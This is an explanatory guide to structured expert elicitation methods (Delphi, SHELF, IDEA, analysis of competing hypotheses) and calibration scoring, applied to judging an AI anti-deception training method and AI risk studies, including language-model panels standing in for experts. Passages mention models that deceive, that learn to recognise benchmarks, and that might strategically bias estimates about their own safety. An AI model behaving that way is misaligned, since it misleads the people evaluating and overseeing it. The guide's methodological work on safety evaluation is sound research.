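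The same two probabilities show whether the test is worth running. Passing would raise the author's estimate from 31% to 40%, and failing would lower it to 10%. If the author had instead said 32% after a pass and 29% after a failure, the result would be just as clear but would hardly change anyone's mind about stronger models.

Useful proxies can be hard to find. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people concerned about AI and sceptics looked for short-term questions that could explain their disagreement. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow that gap by only about one point, on average. For a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned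 group. Much of their disagreement was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century, rather than whether it could eventually do severe harm.

A good record on proxies doesn't settle the larger question either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The year's results were enough to score the benchmark forecasts, but they provided almost no evidence about whether those risk estimates were right.

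Karger and colleagues recommend mixing different questions, including groups of early indicators that each relate to the long-term outcome but not too closely to one another. For the training method, the indicators could include the held-out test and whether a hostile outside team can, within a month, make the model deceive someone. A second test much like the held-out one would add less, because a model that passed one would probably pass the other for the same reasons. The author should also keep a separate estimate for much stronger models, even though nobody can check it yet, because a developer that sees only the resolvable questions may treat them as the whole problem.

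## Structured protocols for questioning experts

The author and the colleague now have a question that a test can settle, but the colleague could still get bad answers by asking it carelessly. Suppose the colleague calls six researchers into a meeting, and the author opens by putting the chance of success at 70%. The others will tend to start from that figure and adjust too little, a mistake psychologists call *anchoring*. If the head of the laboratory then says 75%, a junior researcher who privately thinks 30% may keep quiet. The colleague would leave believing six people had agreed, when perhaps only two had given their own opinion.

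Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When they are 90% sure of each range, usually far fewer than 90% of the ranges contain the true value. If the question is vague, experts may each interpret it differently, as respondents to the surveys of AI risk did.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, reports that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are very poor guides to who will give good estimates. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have a record of it. Instead, they can recruit a varied group and follow a *protocol*, a procedure fixed in advance for asking questions and combining the answers. Three widely used protocols are Delphi, SHELF and IDEA.

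### Delphi

In a Delphi study, the experts never meet. The organiser sends each of them the question, and they reply privately, usually with their reasons. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and they can revise their answers after comparing them with the group's. This continues for several rounds. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can't defer to the head of the laboratory.

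Traditionally, the rounds go on until the experts mostly agree. But Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that researchers have set the threshold for consensus anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement, so the same answers could count as consensus in one study but not in another. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers. Two researchers used it to ask three melanoma specialists how often one type of advanced melanoma spreads within a given time. The specialists answered privately, saw each other's anonymous estimates and reasons, and answered again.

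Experts who are kept apart can't ask each other what they meant. If one of them gives the training method 20% after misreading the question, the others may never find out, and may move towards the mistaken answer. Experts may also drift towards the middle simply because most answers are there. Agreement after three rounds therefore doesn't show that the group has become more accurate.

### SHELF

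In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the facilitator gathers relevant evidence from all the experts and shares it with the group. The experts also practise on unrelated questions, such as how many medals a country will win at a future sporting event. Each expert then privately describes their uncertainty about the quantity of interest, and the process ends with a group discussion, usually in person.

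*Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst estimates how many items will be faulty in a batch of 1,000 from a new manufacturing process. The analyst first gives the lowest and highest credible values, 1 and 100. A facilitator tests these limits by asking how surprised the analyst would be if the true number fell outside them. The analyst then gives a median of 13, meaning that the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. The facilitator asks which side of 13 the analyst would rather bet on, and the analyst adjusts the median until neither side seems the better bet.

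The analyst then splits each half into two equally likely parts, at 5 and 27. This puts about a 25% chance on each of four intervals: 1 to 5, 5 to 13, 13 to 27, and 27 to 100. Software fits a curve to these numbers, and the facilitator reads back what it implies, such as the value that the true number has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If that looks wrong, the analyst changes the earlier answers.

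When there are several experts, they next compare their curves and discuss the differences. They then agree on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. Suppose five researchers expect the training method to remove most deceptive answers, and a sixth has good reasons to expect that it will remove hardly any. An observer who couldn't tell who was right would give some probability to both outcomes, and all six researchers could accept that as a fair summary without changing their minds.

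Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final range artificially narrow, and that the impartial observer helps only if the facilitator is experienced. Even when experts first make their estimates privately, a senior researcher can still dominate the discussion.

### IDEA and the four-step question

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true answer higher or lower than people expect. They use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst averages these.

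Before the discussion, the experts may consult anyone outside the group but not each other. The IDEA guide by Hemming and colleagues also advises organisers to hold back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it. SHELF's organisers share the data before the first round so that experts don't rely only on whatever comes to mind. SHELF's approach seems better for an unpublished training method, since the experts have no other way to learn how the method performed.

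When the answer is a quantity, IDEA uses a four-step question. The organiser in the running example could ask: "Suppose the ordinary copy of the model gives 100 deceptive answers on the held-out test. How many will the copy with the method give?" Each expert would then answer four parts:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
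3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess makes experts think about how badly or well things could go before they have a number to anchor on. The words "realistically" and "plausible" in the questions discourage useless ranges such as 0 to 100. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower answer would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside their own range, which is rarely what people mean.

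One expert may be 60% confident in a range and another 95% confident, so their ranges aren't comparable. The analyst therefore rescales them all to one level, usually 80% or 90%:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose an expert answers 20, 70 and 40, with 60% confidence, and the common level is 80%. Dividing 80 by 60 gives 1.33, so each end of the range moves a third further from the best guess:

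new lowest = 40 − (20 × 1.33) = 13

new highest = 40 + (30 × 1.33) = 80

The best guess stays at 40. If the formula produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of answers, the analyst cuts the range off at the nearest possible value. The formula is only approximate. For example, if the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, each side would have to grow by about half instead of a third. Experts who think the new range misrepresents their views can change it in the second round.

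In an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), which the guide cites, people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and an analyst rescaled the range afterwards. This method is more complicated than asking everyone for an 80% range.

For yes-or-no questions, experts using IDEA give only the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess. IDEA drops the fourth step, in which they say how confident they are in their range, because many people find it hard to give a probability about a probability.

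### Choosing between them

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | Individual, over several rounds | Individual, then one from the group | Individual, before and after discussion |
| Interaction | Anonymous summaries only | Facilitated discussion, usually in person | Facilitated discussion, in person or remote |
| Consensus needed? | Traditionally yes, but not in the food safety version | Yes, on what an impartial observer would believe | No |
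| Group size | Can be large | Up to about 6 | About 6 to 12 |
| Main costs | Repeated rounds, with people dropping out | Training, a skilled facilitator and a meeting | Two rounds, with analysis and a discussion between them |

None of these protocols is quick. Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months to prepare an IDEA exercise, then two to six weeks to question a group on at most 20 to 30 quantities. A developer can't do this for every claim in a safety case, but could do it for the few claims that the release decision depends on.

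IDEA seems the best fit for the training method. Alignment researchers often disagree for reasons that a summary wouldn't reveal, so they need to talk to each other. But the developer also needs to know whether one expert still expects failure after hearing everyone else, and a consensus can hide that.

### Evidence that the protocols help

The IDEA guide gives an example in which discussion helped. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the other guess was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. However, this is a single case from a guide that promotes the protocol, and taking the median instead of the average would also have removed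 most of the error, since the first-round median could not have been above 0.50.

A study at the Australian Department of Defence provides better evidence. The department was thinking of buying an aircraft, codenamed the Skua, that Australian forces had never flown, and wanted to know how many it would lose in use. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how the department's experts used IDEA to answer 17 questions about future losses. The team tested the experts' accuracy with 14 usable *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers already knew or would soon learn.

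In the first round, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer for only 5 of 14 questions (36%). The experts were already using the four-step question, so it doesn't eliminate overconfidence. But when the team combined all the experts' answers with equal weight, the group's 90% ranges contained the true answer for 13 of the 14 questions (93%), more than any individual's did. Overall, neither experience nor self-rated expertise was linked to accuracy.

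The combined ranges did better partly because they were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. The extra width was justified because the individual ranges were much too narrow, but a wider range is less useful to someone who has to make a decision.

The discussion helped individuals more than the group. Eight of the nine experts improved, and their ranges typically contained two or three more true answers. The group's ranges still contained 13 of 14, and its best guesses became only slightly more accurate. Most of the benefit for the department therefore came from asking several people separately and combining their answers, which took little more than an email and a spreadsheet. The discussion also produced more than 200 reasons why losses might be higher or lower, and it revealed that one question had two equally valid meanings, so the organisers split it.

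The study has serious limits. Twenty experts completed both rounds, but the team had to exclude 11 from the accuracy test who had seen or already knew a source containing an answer. Some had followed links that the organisers had listed only as pages to avoid. The organisers also reworded some confusing seed questions between rounds, so clearer wording may explain part of the improvement after the discussion. No comparison group discussed the same questions in an ordinary meeting, so the study can't show how much better IDEA is than what most organisations already do.

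There is even less evidence about which protocol is best. Soares and colleagues found "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing between the methods. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which SHELF's consensus could do better than mathematical ways of combining answers. These included Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. But such comparisons need questions with known answers, and organisers mostly use these protocols when nobody knows the answer.

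### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA organise how experts report their judgments. Intelligence agencies have also tried to improve how analysts reach their judgments. After the September 2001 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States made "structured analytic techniques" mandatory in intelligence work. One of the best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA.

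An analyst using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) draws a table with every possible explanation as a column and every piece of evidence as a row, and rates in each cell how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, then add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely. The analyst also checks whether the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

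A safety researcher could use such a table to work out why a model gives fewer deceptive answers on a benchmark. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the benchmark. The drop in deceptive answers fits both explanations, so the researcher would cross it out and look for evidence that distinguishes between them, such as how the model behaves in conversations that don't look like tests.

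ACH's scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against an explanation, is harder to defend. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one explanation has four pieces of evidence strongly supporting it and a fifth strongly contradicting it, and scores −2. A rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1, so ACH ranks the rival higher. Ignoring support makes sense for a universal claim such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but one contrary fact seldom refutes a claim about a particular country or AI model.

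Heuer's own chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), calls the method "surprisingly effective". Mandel and colleagues tested that claim with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to be trained in ACH and use it, while the other half worked however they liked. Every analyst read about a captive from a region with four fictional tribes and judged how likely he was to belong to each. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the captive (such as whether he used social media), and how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent, the correct probabilities are 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

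On average, the ACH group's probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have done better by ignoring all the information and giving each tribe 25%, which would have been wrong by about 14 points on average. One reason is that the analysts' four probabilities, which should have added up to 100%, added up to an average of 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

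Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful. The correlation between their ratings and each fact's real usefulness was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But their probability estimates were no more accurate. Mandel and colleagues reduced the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across all 50 analysts.

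*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 who used ACH chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion. Only five of the ACH group followed the rule to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and analysts who followed every rule might do better or worse.

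The ACH group also paid less attention to the size of each tribe. Only 3 of the 25 took it into account, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. ACH includes no guidance on such base rates, but the correct answer depended on them. The 12 facts alone slightly favour Acanda, the smallest tribe, so even an analyst who weighed them all perfectly would have chosen wrongly without the population figures.

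In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested ACH on less tidy evidence, which its defenders might consider more realistic. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases with vague wording and informants of varying reliability. The graduates who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more consistent than those of the graduates who didn't. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy, but Karvetski and Mandel cite another in which people's averaged judgments were less accurate after they used ACH than before.

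The evidence for structured techniques in general is weaker. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* made a preliminary review of a few intelligence publications and found that those using such techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. However, careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques, and considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Agencies also teach the techniques differently, according to *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025), so results from one British training course may not apply everywhere.

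A researcher can keep the most useful part of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which is asking whether the evidence would be just as likely under another explanation. The experiments give no reason to keep its scoring. A better approach would be to start from how often similar methods have worked, then give each explanation a probability and check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

### An IDEA session on the training method

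The colleague could use IDEA to ask six researchers how likely the training method is to pass the held-out test. In this invented example, none of the six worked on the method or reports to its author.

**Briefing.** On a short call, the author explains the method and presents the results from the two smaller models, but doesn't mention the 70% estimate. The facilitator reads out the definitions of "deceptive answer" and the other terms, and the experts practise on a question about next week's weather. The facilitator asks them not to discuss the method with each other until they have all answered.

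The facilitator uses the question that the author and the colleague have already agreed on and asks, "Realistically, what is the lowest plausible probability that the method will pass the test? What is the highest? What is your best guess?"

**First round.** The researchers reply privately under codenames. Their best guesses average 60%, but range from 20% to 80%.

**Discussion.** The facilitator starts with the widest disagreement and asks what could make the method fail. Fir, who gave 20%, has seen two similar methods stop working after developers trained the models further on other tasks. Ash, who gave 80%, hadn't considered this. Oak realises they had been comparing the method with a model that had no safety training, although the question says both copies receive the developer's usual training. Elm asks whether the author has tried the method in long conversations, and the author admits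 nobody has.

**Second round.** Everyone answers again in private. The table shows each researcher's best guess, with their lowest and highest plausible probabilities in brackets.

| Codename | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80% (60–90%) | 65% (40–80%) |
| Birch | 70% (50–80%) | 60% (40–75%) |
| Cedar | 60% (40–75%) | 55% (35–75%) |
| Elm | 55% (30–75%) | 50% (30–75%) |
| Fir | 20% (10–40%) | 25% (10–45%) |
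| Oak | 75% (50–90%) | 45% (25–70%) |
| Average | 60% (40–75%) | 50% (30–70%) |

The average best guess fell by 10 points. Half of the drop came from Oak, who had misread the question, and half from people who had heard about Fir's experience and the missing tests.

The colleague should give the developer all six final estimates and the reasons for them, as well as the 50% average. Ash and Fir are still 40 points apart, mainly because they disagree about whether the improvement will survive further training. The author already plans to test that on a smaller model next month, so the colleague can ask the six researchers to answer again when the result comes in.

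## Structured elicitation in AI risk studies

The six researchers in the IDEA session are invented, but real experts have answered questions about AI under similar protocols. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024, on subjects including health care and manufacturing. Two later studies deal with risk in more detail. In one, nine experts estimated how much AI would help criminals attack computer systems, and in the other, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of harm. The experts in both studies judged the size of risks but were not asked whether an alignment approach will succeed.

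### From benchmark scores to damage

Developers often test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer, but the score doesn't show how much damage would follow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried to connect scores to damage for nine kinds of cyberattack. It calculated the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It broke down the chance of success by splitting an attempt into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, all of which have to succeed.

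The team first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from crime data. To estimate the effect of AI, they matched each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The team chose five tasks from each benchmark and ranked them by difficulty. For each task, experts estimated the factor assuming that attackers could freely use an AI that could complete that task but nothing harder. When a new model completes a harder task, a reader can look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again.

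The drawback is that experts must answer many questions. One kind of attack had ten factors with five tasks each, which required 50 estimates per expert. With IDEA's four-step question, each expert had to give 200 numbers in each of two rounds, along with written reasons. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. For the other eight, the team used a language model in place of the experts.

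The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was only a third of the one for a world without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

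Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. These correlations don't show who was right, since an expert with better information could reasonably be both far from the average and sure of the answer. But a developer can't assume that experts whose estimates are far from the rest of the panel's are aware of it.

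The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and hopes instead that the figures will help experts see where they disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that later data can contradict a forecast that damage will rise tenfold much more easily than one that it will rise "significantly".

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

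For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned far more people about far more risks, in less depth. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each figure is based on between 34 and 163 people.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something such as democracy or privacy.

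They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
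|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, they still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more. They considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

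A reader who sees "21%" may picture a million deaths when many of the experts were thinking of a $100 billion loss. Such a loss is much easier to imagine within five years, since cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm and that the thresholds may not be equally serious. The scale also has a gap above $10 billion, where "severe" losses stop, so a $50 billion loss fits no level.

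The experts may also lean towards high estimates. Some of them nominated themselves, which people who worry about AI are more likely to do. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is loose agreement, since 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%.

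The difference between the two scenarios looks like the most useful result for someone interested in safety methods. For instance, the estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points. But the description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined better training methods and another a treaty. Saeri and colleagues also point out that high estimates have more room to fall. They say they did not ask which mitigations will work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations on effectiveness and tractability.

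### Asking about a method instead of a risk

A study of the running example's training method could borrow a lot from the cyber study, but it would need a different question. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use all of an AI's abilities, because people were still getting past the safeguards on the best models. They mention that one could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past those safeguards. In a study of a safety method, the experts would have to estimate the equivalent of that missing probability.

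Asking experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the method would be a poor way to get that number. If all pragmatic efforts together lower the estimate for misalignment by 8 points, one training method might account for a point or less, and few experts could say with any conviction whether it changes their estimate from 17% to 16%.

It would be better to ask about the method directly, at several levels of capability, as the cyber study did for its factors. The organisers could ask: "Suppose the developer's next flagship model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day. How likely is the method to at least halve deceptive answers on the held-out test?" The experts would then answer for tasks that take a week and a month. Someone who gives 75%, 55% and 20% expects the method to become unreliable as models approach month-long tasks, so the developer would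 know when to test it again. But if the method is likely to fail because models learn to recognise tests, the levels should describe that ability instead of skill at software.

The panel would also be harder to recruit. Murray and colleagues got only nine acceptances from 43 invitations, even though cybersecurity is a large profession. Far fewer people know how training affects deception in language models.

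An earlier project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, planned to question experts about alignment itself. Its series of online posts mapped the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and how they depend on one another. One disagreement was whether AI will be aligned by default or whether hardly any possible AI would be. The team wanted to turn the map into software that could calculate the likelihood of various failures from experts' probabilities.

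The team decided not to start by asking for probabilities, because experts who understood a term differently would answer different questions. For example, researchers disagree about what counts as a "mesa-optimizer", roughly a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. Also, people who don't already worry about mesa-optimizers may be unable to say how likely they are, so the answers would come mostly from people who do worry about them.

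The team started with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert receives cards with AI safety terms on them, groups the cards, and adds any that seem to be missing. Meanwhile, an interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other experts would agree. Comparing the results could show where two experts use the same word for different things.

When the team described this plan, it had tried pile sorting only internally and had not worked out how to summarise the results. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, presents the map and a first version of the software, which "can incorporate probability estimates". The project doesn't seem to have published any expert probabilities for it. The team was probably right to settle the meaning of the terms first, but a developer can't act on a study that does only this. IDEA's discussion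 round also helps clarify terms, and the experts still give numbers at the end.

### Language models in place of experts

All of these studies need experts' time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, who noted that few people have deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity. Fewer still also know enough about AI development to give meaningful estimates. Questioning these experts properly is slow and expensive, and participants feared that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

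The circle of researchers doing these studies seems small. Four of the workshop paper's eleven authors also co-wrote the 272-expert study, and one of the four, Malcolm Murray, is the first author of the cyber risk models. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.

The workshop participants discussed skilled general forecasters and language models as substitutes for specialists. Skilled forecasters can match specialists on some questions, but nobody knows whether they could judge, for instance, how much a language model would help at one step of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues had already tried using language models this way, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of models that estimated probabilities for a safety case.

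In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested such panels most thoroughly. They gave five copies of one model the same question and evidence, but told each copy to answer as a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Each copy gave an estimate with reasons. A language model acting as mediator summarised the answers anonymously, and the copies then revised their estimates. Most of the tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

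No one can observe the true chance that a criminal with an AI will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first used questions with known answers. They took the scores of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the others. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was about 5 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. Memory doesn't explain this accuracy, because when the two models had to recall scores on one of the benchmarks without seeing the other scores, their average errors were 13 and 19 points.

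This is a good result, but the questions were fairly easy. A panel that sees the scores of a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger agent can guess a number in between, but a question about a new alignment method rarely comes with such close comparisons. The panels were also worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test had only one round, so it can't show whether the mediator's summary helps. Murray and colleagues found that a second round made little difference to the quality of their model's estimates.

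Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers with AI were to develop working malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5 points, and the Claude panel by about 13. In the second, the ransomware study, the model panels again came close to the humans on probabilities, but not always on quantities. The next table gives each panel's median for an AI that can complete the hardest benchmark task.

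| Factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts and 157,500 for Claude, about 13 times as many. Either figure could be closer to the truth, and a company planning its defences would need to know which. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, both model panels expected only about half as much sea-level rise as the human experts did for 2050 with strong warming.

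Model panels are attractive because they are fast and cheap. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, while the GPT-5.1 panel repeated the ransomware study in eleven minutes for about $11. Organisers can also rerun a panel when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the ice-sheet question, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by between 11% and 28%.

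### Why five models are not five experts

Combining several people's judgments helps most when they know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, and telling them to play different experts changes little. In the ransomware study, the answers of different "experts" played by the same model were typically 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after the mediator's summary. When two different models played the same expert, their answers were 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 afterwards. Near-unanimity among the five copies is therefore mostly a result of their being the same model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models. Even these may understate the uncertainty, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

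Models can also be sensitive to wording that doesn't confuse people. The ransomware worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, followed by a question about how large the average ransom would be with AI. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five copies in each model panel multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the copies started near $550,000.

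The second round made this mistake worse for Claude. One copy started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After seeing much lower estimates from the others, it cut its own to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. Anonymous feedback can't stop a correct minority from deferring to the majority. The Claude panel's written reasons didn't mention the $165,000 either, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's longer reasoning. They looked there because the estimates were so far from the human panel's, so without that panel the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

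A similar problem probably affected the eight cyber risk models that had no human panel. In two of them, expected damage fell when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the language model also replaced wide, skewed ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowers the average regardless of how AI affects attackers. A cybersecurity expert reviewed all of the language model's estimates for implausible values, but the effect remained in the results.

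Another objection to using models to judge the safety of models is what Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity." They warn that as models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates could become biased, perhaps strategically. This is especially awkward for the training method, because a developer that asks its own model whether the method prevents deception has to trust the model's honesty, which is itself in doubt. Using another company's model helps, but that model may share the same faults.

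There is no clear sign yet that models understate the risks of AI. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates for some quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts', but Claude Opus 4.1 later gave much higher estimates for the same kind of attack. This inconsistency looks more like ordinary unreliability than deliberate understatement, although it is hard to tell the two apart from a few studies.

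Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust even accurate estimates from a model, and they favour combining models with human oversight. Nobody has shown that a panel of models can predict whether an alignment approach will succeed, but the ransom question suggests that a panel could help with the more modest task of finding ambiguous questions. Before sending the question about the held-out test to six researchers, the colleague could have models from two companies each answer it several times for a few dollars, then ignore the probabilities and read the reasoning for signs that the question has more than one meaning.

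## Checking calibration when outcomes are slow to arrive

A developer who hears "70%" from a researcher needs to know how far to trust that researcher's probabilities. Weather forecasters can show their record, because they predict rain every day and soon find out whether they were right. An alignment researcher may wait years to learn whether a method worked, so checking the researcher's calibration has to start with claims that can be settled sooner.

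### Scoring ten predictions

Friedman and colleagues graded forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a researcher predicts whether each of ten experiments will succeed. They give five experiments an 80% chance of success, and four of those succeed. They give the other five a 20% chance, and one succeeds. Eight of the predictions were on the correct side of 50% and score 0.2² = 0.04 each. The other two score 0.8² = 0.64 each. The total is 1.60, so the average is 0.16.

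Two colleagues predict the results of the same ten experiments. One says 50% every time. The other agrees with the researcher about which experiments are promising but says 95% and 5% where the researcher says 80% and 20%.

| Predictions | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

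The middle columns come from a standard formula, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used to find out what good forecasters do well:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the squared gap between a stated probability and how often predictions made with that probability came true. For the colleague who said 95%, that is (0.95 − 0.80)². *Resolution* measures how well someone tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the success rate in each group of predictions and the overall success rate, here (0.80 − 0.50)². Variability depends only on the events and is 0.25 for all three people because half of the experiments succeeded.

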